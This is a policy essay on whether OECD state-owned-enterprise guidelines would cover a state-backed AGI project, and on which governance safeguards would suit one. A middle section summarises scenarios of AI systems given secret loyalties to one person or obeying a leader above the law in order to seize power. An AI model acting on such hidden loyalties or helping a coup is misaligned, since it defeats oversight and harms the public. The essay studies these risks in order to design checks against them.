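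These studies don't test whether insulated boards prevent serious accidents or abuses. The closest thing to a measure of safety in the Italian study is water leakage. The Post Office's wrongful prosecutions wouldn't have appeared in data on staffing, and may have improved its accounts, since sub-postmasters had to repay losses that had never happened.

Even a study designed to measure disasters would need a very large sample. Suppose one state company in a thousand has a disaster each year. The 3,473 majority-owned Italian companies would then have had about 24 disasters between 2012 and 2018. If insulated boards prevented a quarter of them, there would have been 18, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of six.

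Secrecy makes measurement even harder, because researchers depend on published accounts and registers of directors, which a company doing classified work might withhold. An insulated board could prevent abuse of power by refusing a minister who wanted to use the company against his opponents, but it could also protect executives who misused the company themselves. Neither effect is likely to show up in profit and employment figures.

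## Would a state-backed AGI project fall under the Guidelines?

Whether the Guidelines cover an AGI project depends on its legal form and who controls it, not on its cost or how dangerous the work is. The Guidelines could cover one project but not another with the same staff, computers and government funding, because the first is a company and the second is part of a ministry.

### The scope test

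First, national law must recognise the project as an enterprise. Companies qualify through their legal form, but a statutory corporation qualifies only if its work is largely economic, meaning that a private firm could do it for profit. Collecting compulsory government fees normally doesn't count as economic work.

Second, the state must own or control the enterprise. The simplest case is a majority of the votes, which several ownership entities can hold between them if they act together. The OECD also accepts "an equivalent degree of control", which a state can have if it may appoint the chief executive or most of the directors, or can otherwise control the company's material decisions. Veto rights or a golden share count when they confer decisive influence. Long-term use of most of a company's assets can also count, which could matter for a developer that reserves its data centres for the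 government. In exceptional cases, a contract is enough.

Several kinds of state involvement fall outside the test. Influence through "bona fide regulation" normally isn't control. The test also normally excludes bodies that perform general government functions, such as central banks, and companies in which the state invests only through asset managers or pension funds that hold the voting rights, provided the state has no other form of control.

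The last exclusion covers companies that the state owns or controls for a limited and well-defined period because of insolvency. If NatAI, an imaginary AGI developer, went bankrupt and the government ran it for a year while looking for a buyer, the Guidelines would normally not cover it. If the government's control had no end date, the exclusion would be hard to defend. The US government has controlled Fannie Mae through a conservatorship since 2008, and the OECD counts the company as an SOE.

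### Five possible forms

Suppose first that a defence ministry builds NatAI as one of its own laboratories. NatAI has no separate legal personality and gives its models to the armed forces for free. The government controls it completely, but it isn't an enterprise, so it falls outside the Guidelines. It would fall under them if the ministry turned it into a statutory corporation that mainly sold access to its models. Private developers already sell such access, so this would clearly be an economic activity.

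The Guidelines cover wholly state-owned companies. On a literal reading, this includes NatAI even if it works only for the defence ministry, because the OECD applies its condition about economic activity only to statutory corporations. The government might argue that such work isn't economic, but this argument is weak, since private developers sell AI to defence ministries for profit.

A private developer with a minority state stake falls outside the Guidelines unless something else gives the state control. The OECD adds direct and indirect holdings together, so if the treasury held 20% of NatAI, a state bank 17% and a state power company 15%, the state would have 52% and NatAI would be an SOE. One large stake may also be enough if other investors don't vote. If the treasury held 35% and shareholders usually cast only 65% of the possible votes, the treasury would have about 54% of the votes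 cast and could elect the board. The OECD's definition includes arrangements that give the state decisive influence in practice, though it doesn't mention turnout.

Whether a private developer with a golden share falls under the Guidelines depends on what the state can block. The US government has such a share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A veto over NatAI's chief executive, budget and every large training run would amount to control, but a right to stop it moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't, because managers could run the business for years without asking the government anything. A veto over new model releases is harder to judge. It can't force NatAI to build anything, but a developer that needs a minister's consent for every release has to plan its research around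 what the minister will accept. That looks like decisive influence, so NatAI should probably count as an SOE.

The government could get almost the same power through a licence, and NatAI would then usually fall outside the Guidelines. If a regulator licenses every large developer under published safety standards, its refusal to approve a model is ordinary regulation. The OECD doesn't define "bona fide", but a licence that had no published criteria, or that let a ministry approve the chief executive, would be hard to defend as bona fide regulation. The OECD also notes that monopoly rights can sometimes give the state de facto control, so a government that licensed only one developer would have a weaker case that it was only regulating than one that licensed five.

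### The US government's stake in Intel

The US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Department of Commerce would pay Intel $8.87 billion from two existing federal programmes and receive up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Of those, 158.7 million stay in escrow until Intel receives payments under Secure Enclave, one of the two programmes. The department also has five-year warrants to buy roughly another 5% at $20 a share. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry (chip-manufacturing) business falls below 51%.

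Intel describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board doesn't recommend. It can vote as it likes in three situations:

- when a proposal would have Intel break the agreement or the warrants;
- when a proposal would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government;
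- when a proposal would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

It also doesn't have to vote in a way that breaks the law.

This is ownership, but it doesn't make Intel an SOE. Even if the department exercised all its warrants, it would have only about 15% of the shares. The department is Intel's largest shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, but on most questions the board decides how it votes. The terms keep the government out of the boardroom, but Intel warned investors that this voting arrangement would reduce their own influence over the choice of directors.

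The government had more power over Intel before it owned any shares than it did afterwards. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers that emerged from a shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that rejecting the deal would "have consequences". The papers give Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, argues that the deal was illegal and extortionate (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026).

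A single deal made under pressure doesn't show that the state controls Intel's material decisions, but repeated pressure might. The same question arises at Nvidia, where the state holds no shares. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after President Trump intervened, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. If a president could regularly decide who ran Nvidia, the company would arguably meet the OECD's test. One intervention doesn't establish that power, particularly if the directors wanted Huang back anyway.

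The government can also receive part of a company's revenue without owning any of the company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a condition under which Nvidia and AMD share 15% of their revenue from certain chip exports with the government, an arrangement that doesn't give it voting rights in either company.

### State money in AI developers

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the US government had taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired stakes during Trump's second term. The examples CBS News gives are chipmakers, mining companies and other industrial firms.

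OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the US government 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic had held no such talks as of July, according to a Reuters source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump later told TIME he might take stakes in both companies but firmly rejected nationalising the leading developers. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would make the state a part-owner, but it would not make either company an SOE.

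Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, became a significant minority shareholder in Elon Musk's xAI by investing $3 billion in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Humain is an SOE under the OECD's test, but its minority stake doesn't make xAI one. Investors from the United Arab Emirates also joined OpenAI's funding round in November, though Nairametrics doesn't identify them as state-owned.

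DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is harder to classify. Its funding round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026 included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Whether the state gained control depends on how many votes the state investors hold between them, whether they can appoint directors, and how much say the Communist Party has over the company's decisions.

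### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and must ensure the company fixes any problems.

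The accord isn't ownership, because it gives the state no shares, votes or vetoes. It creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and each company designates its own board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will also meet to develop the standards themselves. The accord is hardly regulation either, because a company that ignores a voluntary promise breaks no new rule. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If Congress made the audits compulsory for every large developer, they would become regulation, but the companies would still fall outside the Guidelines.

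### Four proposals for an AGI project

The main proposals for organising an AGI project give more detail about owners than about directors or regulators.

| Proposal | Owners | Directors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The state, or private companies working with it | Not specified | No separate regulator specified |
| Soft nationalisation | Mainly private investors, perhaps with a state stake | Existing boards, perhaps with state appointees | The government that also steers the companies |
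| Intelsat-style project | Member countries or companies they designate | Governors with votes weighted by investment | Intelsat offers no model for a safety regulator |
| Open global investment | Investors and governments worldwide | A stronger board, with no set selection method | The host government, and other governments in their own territory |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that a private start-up shouldn't control superintelligence, because a government has an established chain of command and is restrained by courts and a legislature. He left the legal form open, suggesting it could be a joint venture or defence contracts with private developers. A joint venture in which the government held most of the votes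 would be an SOE, while a private contractor normally wouldn't be.

Under soft nationalisation, the government gradually gains control over private developers without buying them outright. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the US government was more likely to do this than to take full ownership. It could start with security rules and staff vetting, then add large contracts, and later shares or board seats. This would let it respond to new dangers without taking over companies it may not know how to run. But a developer could become an SOE without anyone announcing it, because no single step would look like a takeover. The government would therefore need to repeat the scope test each time it gained a new power.

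Under other proposals, countries would share a project. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, have examined Intelsat as a model. A group of countries set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members had votes in proportion to their investment. The United States started with a majority of the votes, which it held through Comsat, a private company with 15 directors, three of them appointed by the president. Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes.

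The OECD's test for state-owned enterprises is a poor fit for an AGI project backed by several governments. A treaty organisation may not be an enterprise under any national law, and the test depends on whether "the state", in the singular, has control. If five governments each held 20% of an AGI project, no single state would control it, although it would be wholly government-owned. The Guidelines might then not apply, even though the owners would face many of the problems the Guidelines address.

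Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would instead keep AGI development in one or more companies with shareholders around the world. He describes the model as close to the status quo and doesn't claim to be highly confident in it. In one version, foreign governments may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government regulates the company and can stop unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise it. The company also spreads its data centres across several countries, making them harder for any one government to seize.

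Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world than a US national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own everything (1 − 0.042). His proposal compares less favourably if the United States shares the benefits abroad. The comparison also covers only wealth, and votes in the company could be distributed much more unequally.

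One of his examples has three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Suppose the company issues 900 million shares of the first class, 98 million of the second and 2 million of the third. A government that held all the shares in the third class would own 0.2% of the company's shares but have 2 billion of its 3.88 billion votes (51.5%), so the company would be an SOE. The 20% limit on each country's shares wouldn't prevent this unless it also applied to votes.

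Bostrom suggests that the board meet more often than usual and have more resources for internal oversight, but his outline doesn't specify who would nominate directors or how independent they must be. It also lets the host government buy shares, subsidise the company and hinder its competitors while setting its safety rules. It doesn't assign these roles to separate public bodies, so a government could follow the outline and still have a financial interest in approving the company's next model.

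## Which parts of the model would work for an AGI project?

A government that owned an AGI developer outright would have an even stronger interest in approving the next model, because all the profit would go to the state. The Guidelines address such conflicts by separating the state's roles, choosing directors on merit and limiting what ministers may order. No government is known to have run an AGI developer under them, so any judgment about a particular rule is an inference from its wording and from how it has worked in other industries.

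### A regulator with nothing to gain from a launch

Suppose safety tests delay a new model from NatAI, the imaginary AGI developer, by a month, and the delay costs the company EUR 400 million in profit. If private investors own NatAI and the state taxes profits at 25%, the treasury loses EUR 100 million. If the state owns all of NatAI, it loses the full EUR 400 million, so a cabinet that controls both the company and the regulator has four times as much to gain from lenient tests.

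Guideline III.A, which separates ownership from regulation, addresses this conflict directly and would need little change. But a cabinet that wants to beat a rival country to AGI has a reason to hurry the tests even if it owns no shares, so moving the shares to another ministry doesn't remove that reason.

The closest precedent, the US Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar problem. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and also to license those stations and protect the public from them. The commission also made the country's nuclear weapons. It didn't own the commercial power stations, but it wanted the industry to succeed. Its reactor development division controlled much of the safety research, and the division's head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor. When the commission held hearings on emergency cooling systems in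 1972, engineers from its own laboratories were less confident in the systems than the commission officially was.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and weapons and research to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC had no reactor programme to promote, and it was willing to impose large costs on the industry. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because a computer program had miscalculated how much stress an earthquake would put on their pipes.

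The split didn't change attitudes immediately. Two weeks after that order, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook remained at the NRC, which had taken over the previous agency's licensing staff.

The split also left out military work. The Department of Energy ran the weapons plants and judged their safety itself, without needing an NRC licence. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that had run it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created a separate safety board for such plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject.

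An AGI project might do its most dangerous work for the armed forces, and a regulator limited to civilian products would miss it. Under the OECD's advice on main customers, the defence ministry shouldn't own NatAI either. But that advice is about fair procurement, and the OECD has no rule for customers that control military forces.

A regulator's legal independence may not protect it either. By law, a president may remove a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of these grounds.

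### Few candidates, and fewer without a stake

Merit-based nomination suits an AGI project in principle, but candidates are scarce. Most people who understand how to train the most advanced models work for a handful of companies, which usually pay them partly in shares. Suppose 400 people in the country know enough to question NatAI's engineers. If 80% of them work for AI companies or hold shares in one, 80 people remain. If 40 of those could get a security clearance, and 10 of the 40 would accept a seat, the panel has ten candidates. Chile's system would need 12, because it requires a list of three for each of four seats.

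The figures are invented, but they show how reasonable conditions can quickly exhaust a small pool of candidates. A government could widen the pool by letting candidates sell their shares on appointment, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. It could also fill most seats with people who aren't AI researchers. Two or three experts could notice when an engineer's answer is evasive, while the other directors might come from auditing, the courts or nuclear safety. The board would then need its own technical staff, because so few experts can't examine a large research programme between meetings.

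The OECD's advice on directors' pay would work well for NatAI. The OECD recommends paying directors enough to attract good candidates but advises against linking their pay to performance, because that could tie their interests to those of the executives and encourage short-term risks. A bonus for launching a model on time would reward NatAI's directors for approving a decision they are supposed to question.

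The Guidelines don't address security clearances. If NatAI's board papers are classified, the government can exclude a director from every important discussion by withdrawing her clearance, even if the law forbids dismissing her. US courts rarely review the merits of such decisions. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, one day before his contract as an adviser ran out. The commission cited his character and his communist associations, but he had also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

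The OECD's advice to remove directors only for good cause is also too weak for NatAI, because it appears only in an annotation. Even a director the panel chose well can't usefully oppose a minister if she expects to be dismissed or lose her clearance within a day.

### Power in the wrong hands

Limits on ministerial instructions prevent bad prices and wasteful investment at an electricity company, and at an AGI project they might also prevent a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar point about police and armies, which can disobey an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader might no longer need their cooperation.

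Forethought describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. AI systems could openly put one person's orders above the law. They could be secretly loyal to someone else while appearing to serve an institution. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. All three would require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its report. Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high, but its case relies on reasoning and invented scenarios because nobody has yet staged such a coup.

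An elected leader might be the one to misuse the project. As commander-in-chief, a president could tell NatAI to build military systems that obey him even when his orders conflict with the law, and justify this as normal military discipline. He could also use NatAI's best model to plan his re-election. A board with real independence could refuse both requests, so Guidelines II.B and II.C would be more valuable here than at an ordinary company.

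But independence could also protect a plotter inside the project. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government puts a scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge of a single national project and gives him broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. More distance from the government would have made his plan easier.

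The same danger exists under private ownership. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a private company's executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin to use it to gain power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or one person.

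According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over how its AI behaves. If the AI became powerful enough, nine unelected directors could have more influence than the cabinet. The Guidelines protect a board from the state on the assumption that the state can always take back control. That assumption is safe for a railway but might not hold for an AGI project.

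Forethought thinks a single national project would make all this more likely. No other developer would have the skill to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the government and the army would depend on one supplier. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. But it could reduce racing between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open how well one project could use checks and balances.

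Forethought recommends that several people share control over sensitive uses, whether or not there is one project. For example, it suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several officials, and that a court might also have a veto. The Guidelines have no equivalent, because they divide authority between the owner, the board and management but don't regulate how customers use the product. NatAI would need such a rule, and it would work only if the officials didn't all owe their jobs to the same person.

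### Two consents

Bostrom has argued that private ownership under government rules creates something close to a double veto. A president who wanted a privately owned NatAI to produce propaganda against his opponents would need the company's agreement, and the government could forbid NatAI from selling a dangerous product. In a state-run project, either would need only the government's consent.

The argument depends on the company being able to refuse the government's demands. US officials told Intel that their demand for shares was not a negotiation, and an AGI developer would face more pressure than a chipmaker. Forethought expects that a government would intervene in a private AGI project, and that the resulting state-led project would be hasty. But the threat of intervention also makes the government's veto credible. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of developer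 to become a de facto world government, because the state starts with far more force and can take the company over.

Forethought also objects that corporate governance was never designed or tested to control political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. Bostrom responds to a similar worry by arguing that officials misuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He suspects that the question may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. Trust in particular people is a weak basis for a permanent institution, since those people will change.

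Another gap is that a veto works only if someone has to ask for permission, so it wouldn't stop an executive who secretly uses a model inside the company. The two sides might also both want to approve the same use. For example, a president who wants help with an election and a company that wants a lower tax bill could both consent.

A state-owned company could also require two consents if the minister couldn't dismiss its directors or choose them all. The number of independent decisions matters more than who owns the shares. Forethought's recommendations favour different forms of ownership. To reduce the risk of a coup, it prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation and wants contracts that let either side veto dangerous projects. It prefers a government-led project when considering that the first AGI project might become a world government. Forethought's *What an international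 project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a project shared between countries, but raises concerns that it could be bureaucratic and make worse decisions.

### No market price, little publicity and no time

NatAI could raise its return on capital by skipping tests, so the Guidelines' profit target would reward the wrong decision. If it were also the country's only AGI project, its owner would have no similar company to compare it with.

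The OECD suggests that an owner in this position compare parts of the company's work instead. The owner could compare NatAI's computing costs or security breaches with those of other organisations. Safety is harder to measure, but outsiders could plant known faults in test models and count how many NatAI finds. If it found 14 out of 20, the owner could estimate that it misses roughly 30% of faults. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so this would probably be an underestimate.

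Secrecy weakens the Guidelines' next safeguard, publicity. The OECD's disclosure rules exempt essential corporate confidentiality, and at a classified project that exemption would cover most of the important facts. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months but learned the details of the wartime atomic bomb project only after he became president. Forethought suggests giving legislators from all major parties the full information and publishing a redacted version. This would let the opposition object, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak secrets.

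The OECD's procedures may also be too slow. Chile's last selection of Codelco directors took seven months. A New Zealand minister has 12 sitting days to show Parliament a direction they have issued, which is about four weeks because Parliament usually sits three days a week. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. In four weeks, a research team of such systems could do at least two years' worth of thinking, and possibly more than 20. In the annotation to I.C, the OECD accepts that a government may need to intervene ad hoc in an emergency, provided that any crisis measure includes, from the start, a plan for ending it. The OECD was writing about emergency financial support, but the condition would suit an AGI project too.

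Finally, the defence ministry could be NatAI's largest customer as well as part of the government that owns it. The OECD recommends that an SOE and the state deal with each other on market terms, but a secret military system has no market price. The ministry could also put pressure on NatAI by threatening to cut its orders, without any formal instruction being recorded. The British Treasury had much the same power over electricity boards that depended on its loans.

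### An order to deploy before the tests are finished

Suppose NatAI finishes training a model that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Tests for dangerous faults and secret loyalties will take six more weeks. On Tuesday an intelligence report suggests that a rival country has deployed a similar system, and the defence minister orders NatAI to give the model to the armed forces by Friday.

A minister who wants to skip a model's tests because of a threat may be right about the threat, but he may also remember that earlier models passed. If the tests find a serious fault in one model out of ten, skipping them will usually do no harm, and each time it does none, the tests will look less necessary.

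| Arrangement | Who can stop the order | How the government could overcome them |
|---|---|---|
| Project run by the ministry | The prime minister, or staff who refuse to carry it out | Replace the staff |
| Guidelines-style board | The board | Replace the board, withdraw clearances or cut orders |
| The same board with an independent regulator and published directions | The board and the regulator | Replace the regulator's heads, pass an emergency law or seize the model |

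In the ministry-run project, the head of NatAI is a civil servant. She can ask for the order in writing and warn the minister about the missing tests. If the order is lawful, she has to obey or resign, and if she resigns, the minister can appoint a deputy in her place the same afternoon. A large group of engineers could still stop him by refusing to hand over the model, since he can't replace them all by Friday. That protection would disappear if AI systems did the engineers' work. Legislators might not learn about the order for months, if at all.

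With a Guidelines-style board, the minister has to write to NatAI's chair through the ownership entity. The board meets on Wednesday and refuses, because releasing a model is an operational decision and isn't on the published list of matters on which the owner can give instructions. On Thursday the ownership entity, as sole shareholder, dismisses all nine directors and appoints replacements, who approve the release that evening. The dismissed directors can tell the press that they have lost their jobs, but they may commit a crime if they explain why. Ukraine's cabinet removed Naftogaz's chief executive about as quickly by suspending the company's board.

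This board also does nothing to prevent the opposite mistake. If the directors themselves wanted to release the model early to impress customers, the arm's-length rule would bar the minister from intervening.

In the third arrangement, a statute forbids NatAI to release any model, including to the armed forces, without a certificate from the safety regulator. The minister can direct NatAI to apply for a certificate quickly but not to release a model without one. He has to publish the direction or, if it contains secrets, show it within a day to a legislative committee with opposition members. The regulator tests the model with its own staff rather than relying on the company's assurances the way the Post Office's owner did. The certificate requirement also applies to releases that the board wants, which the second arrangement leaves unchecked.

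On Wednesday the regulator refuses. The minister could try to get round the refusal by having the regulator's heads dismissed, as happened to Hanson at the NRC, but their successors would have to sign a certificate without test results. He could also ask the legislature for an emergency law. If it passed one after hearing the regulator's objections, an elected majority would have chosen to take the risk, which might be a bad decision but wouldn't be a seizure of power.

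The minister could also send officials to copy the model, and a legal veto is of little use against someone who already has the files. NatAI could make this harder by encrypting the model and splitting the key between the company and the regulator, so that neither could decrypt it alone. This wouldn't stop a government prepared to arrest the key holders, but the minister would then need police officers to carry out his order, and each officer could refuse.

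### The changes and their costs

The scenario suggests that the Guidelines need additions more than deletions. The table lists the main additions, none of which has been tried at an AGI project.

| Change | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory safety regulator that also covers military work | Slower releases, and competition with NatAI for experts | Inference from the gaps left by the 1974 split |
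| Several bodies, including the opposition, nominate directors | Deadlock and party bargaining over seats | Inference from Chile, where one president can fill every seat |
| Only a court can remove directors or withdraw their clearances | A bad director, or even a spy, stays longer | Inference from Naftogaz and Oppenheimer |
| Ministers must publish directions or show them to a committee with opposition members | Leaks, and warning to rival countries | New Zealand's law, adapted for secrecy |
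| The regulator and outside auditors can inspect models, training data and records of use | More people who could steal or leak them | Forethought's proposal |
| Sensitive uses need several people's approval | Delay in a real emergency | Forethought's proposal |
| Safety measures replace the profit target | Weaker pressure to control costs | Inference from the OECD's advice on benchmarking |

Requiring more approvals stops more dangerous releases but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose the minister, the board and the regulator each approve 30% of dangerous releases and block 10% of safe ones. If all three had to agree and judged independently, they would approve only 2.7% of dangerous releases (0.3³) but block 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). Requiring all three approvals is worthwhile if a dangerous release could do irreversible harm and a blocked safe one can go ahead a month later. It looks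 worse if a rival country can do serious damage during that month.

The benefit also shrinks if the three don't judge independently. If one president had chosen all of them for their loyalty, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the share of dangerous releases they approved could be close to 30% again. Changes to appointments and removals therefore have to come before extra approvals.

Stopping a model should be easier than releasing one. NatAI's board, the regulator and the minister could each be able to pause a release alone, while a release would need approval from all three. A minister could abuse the power to pause too, for instance by pausing a model that his opponents found useful. A pause could therefore expire after 14 days unless a second body agreed to extend it.

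An emergency procedure could reduce the harm from delay. The regulator might finish the most important tests in three days and allow a limited release, with a fixed end date and a record of every use. Ministers might declare an emergency each time, much as Romanian ministries repeatedly used interim appointments. An annual cap on the total days under emergency permission would make that harder.

All these protections depend on a law that a later majority could repeal. A constitutional amendment or a treaty would last longer, but it could also lock in mistakes about a technology that nobody yet understands well. Forethought suggests that an international project begin with an explicitly temporary arrangement, which its members would renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. If NatAI's rules expired at the end of such a period, a leader could escape them by blocking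 the negotiations. The old rules should therefore stay in force until the parties agree on new ones.
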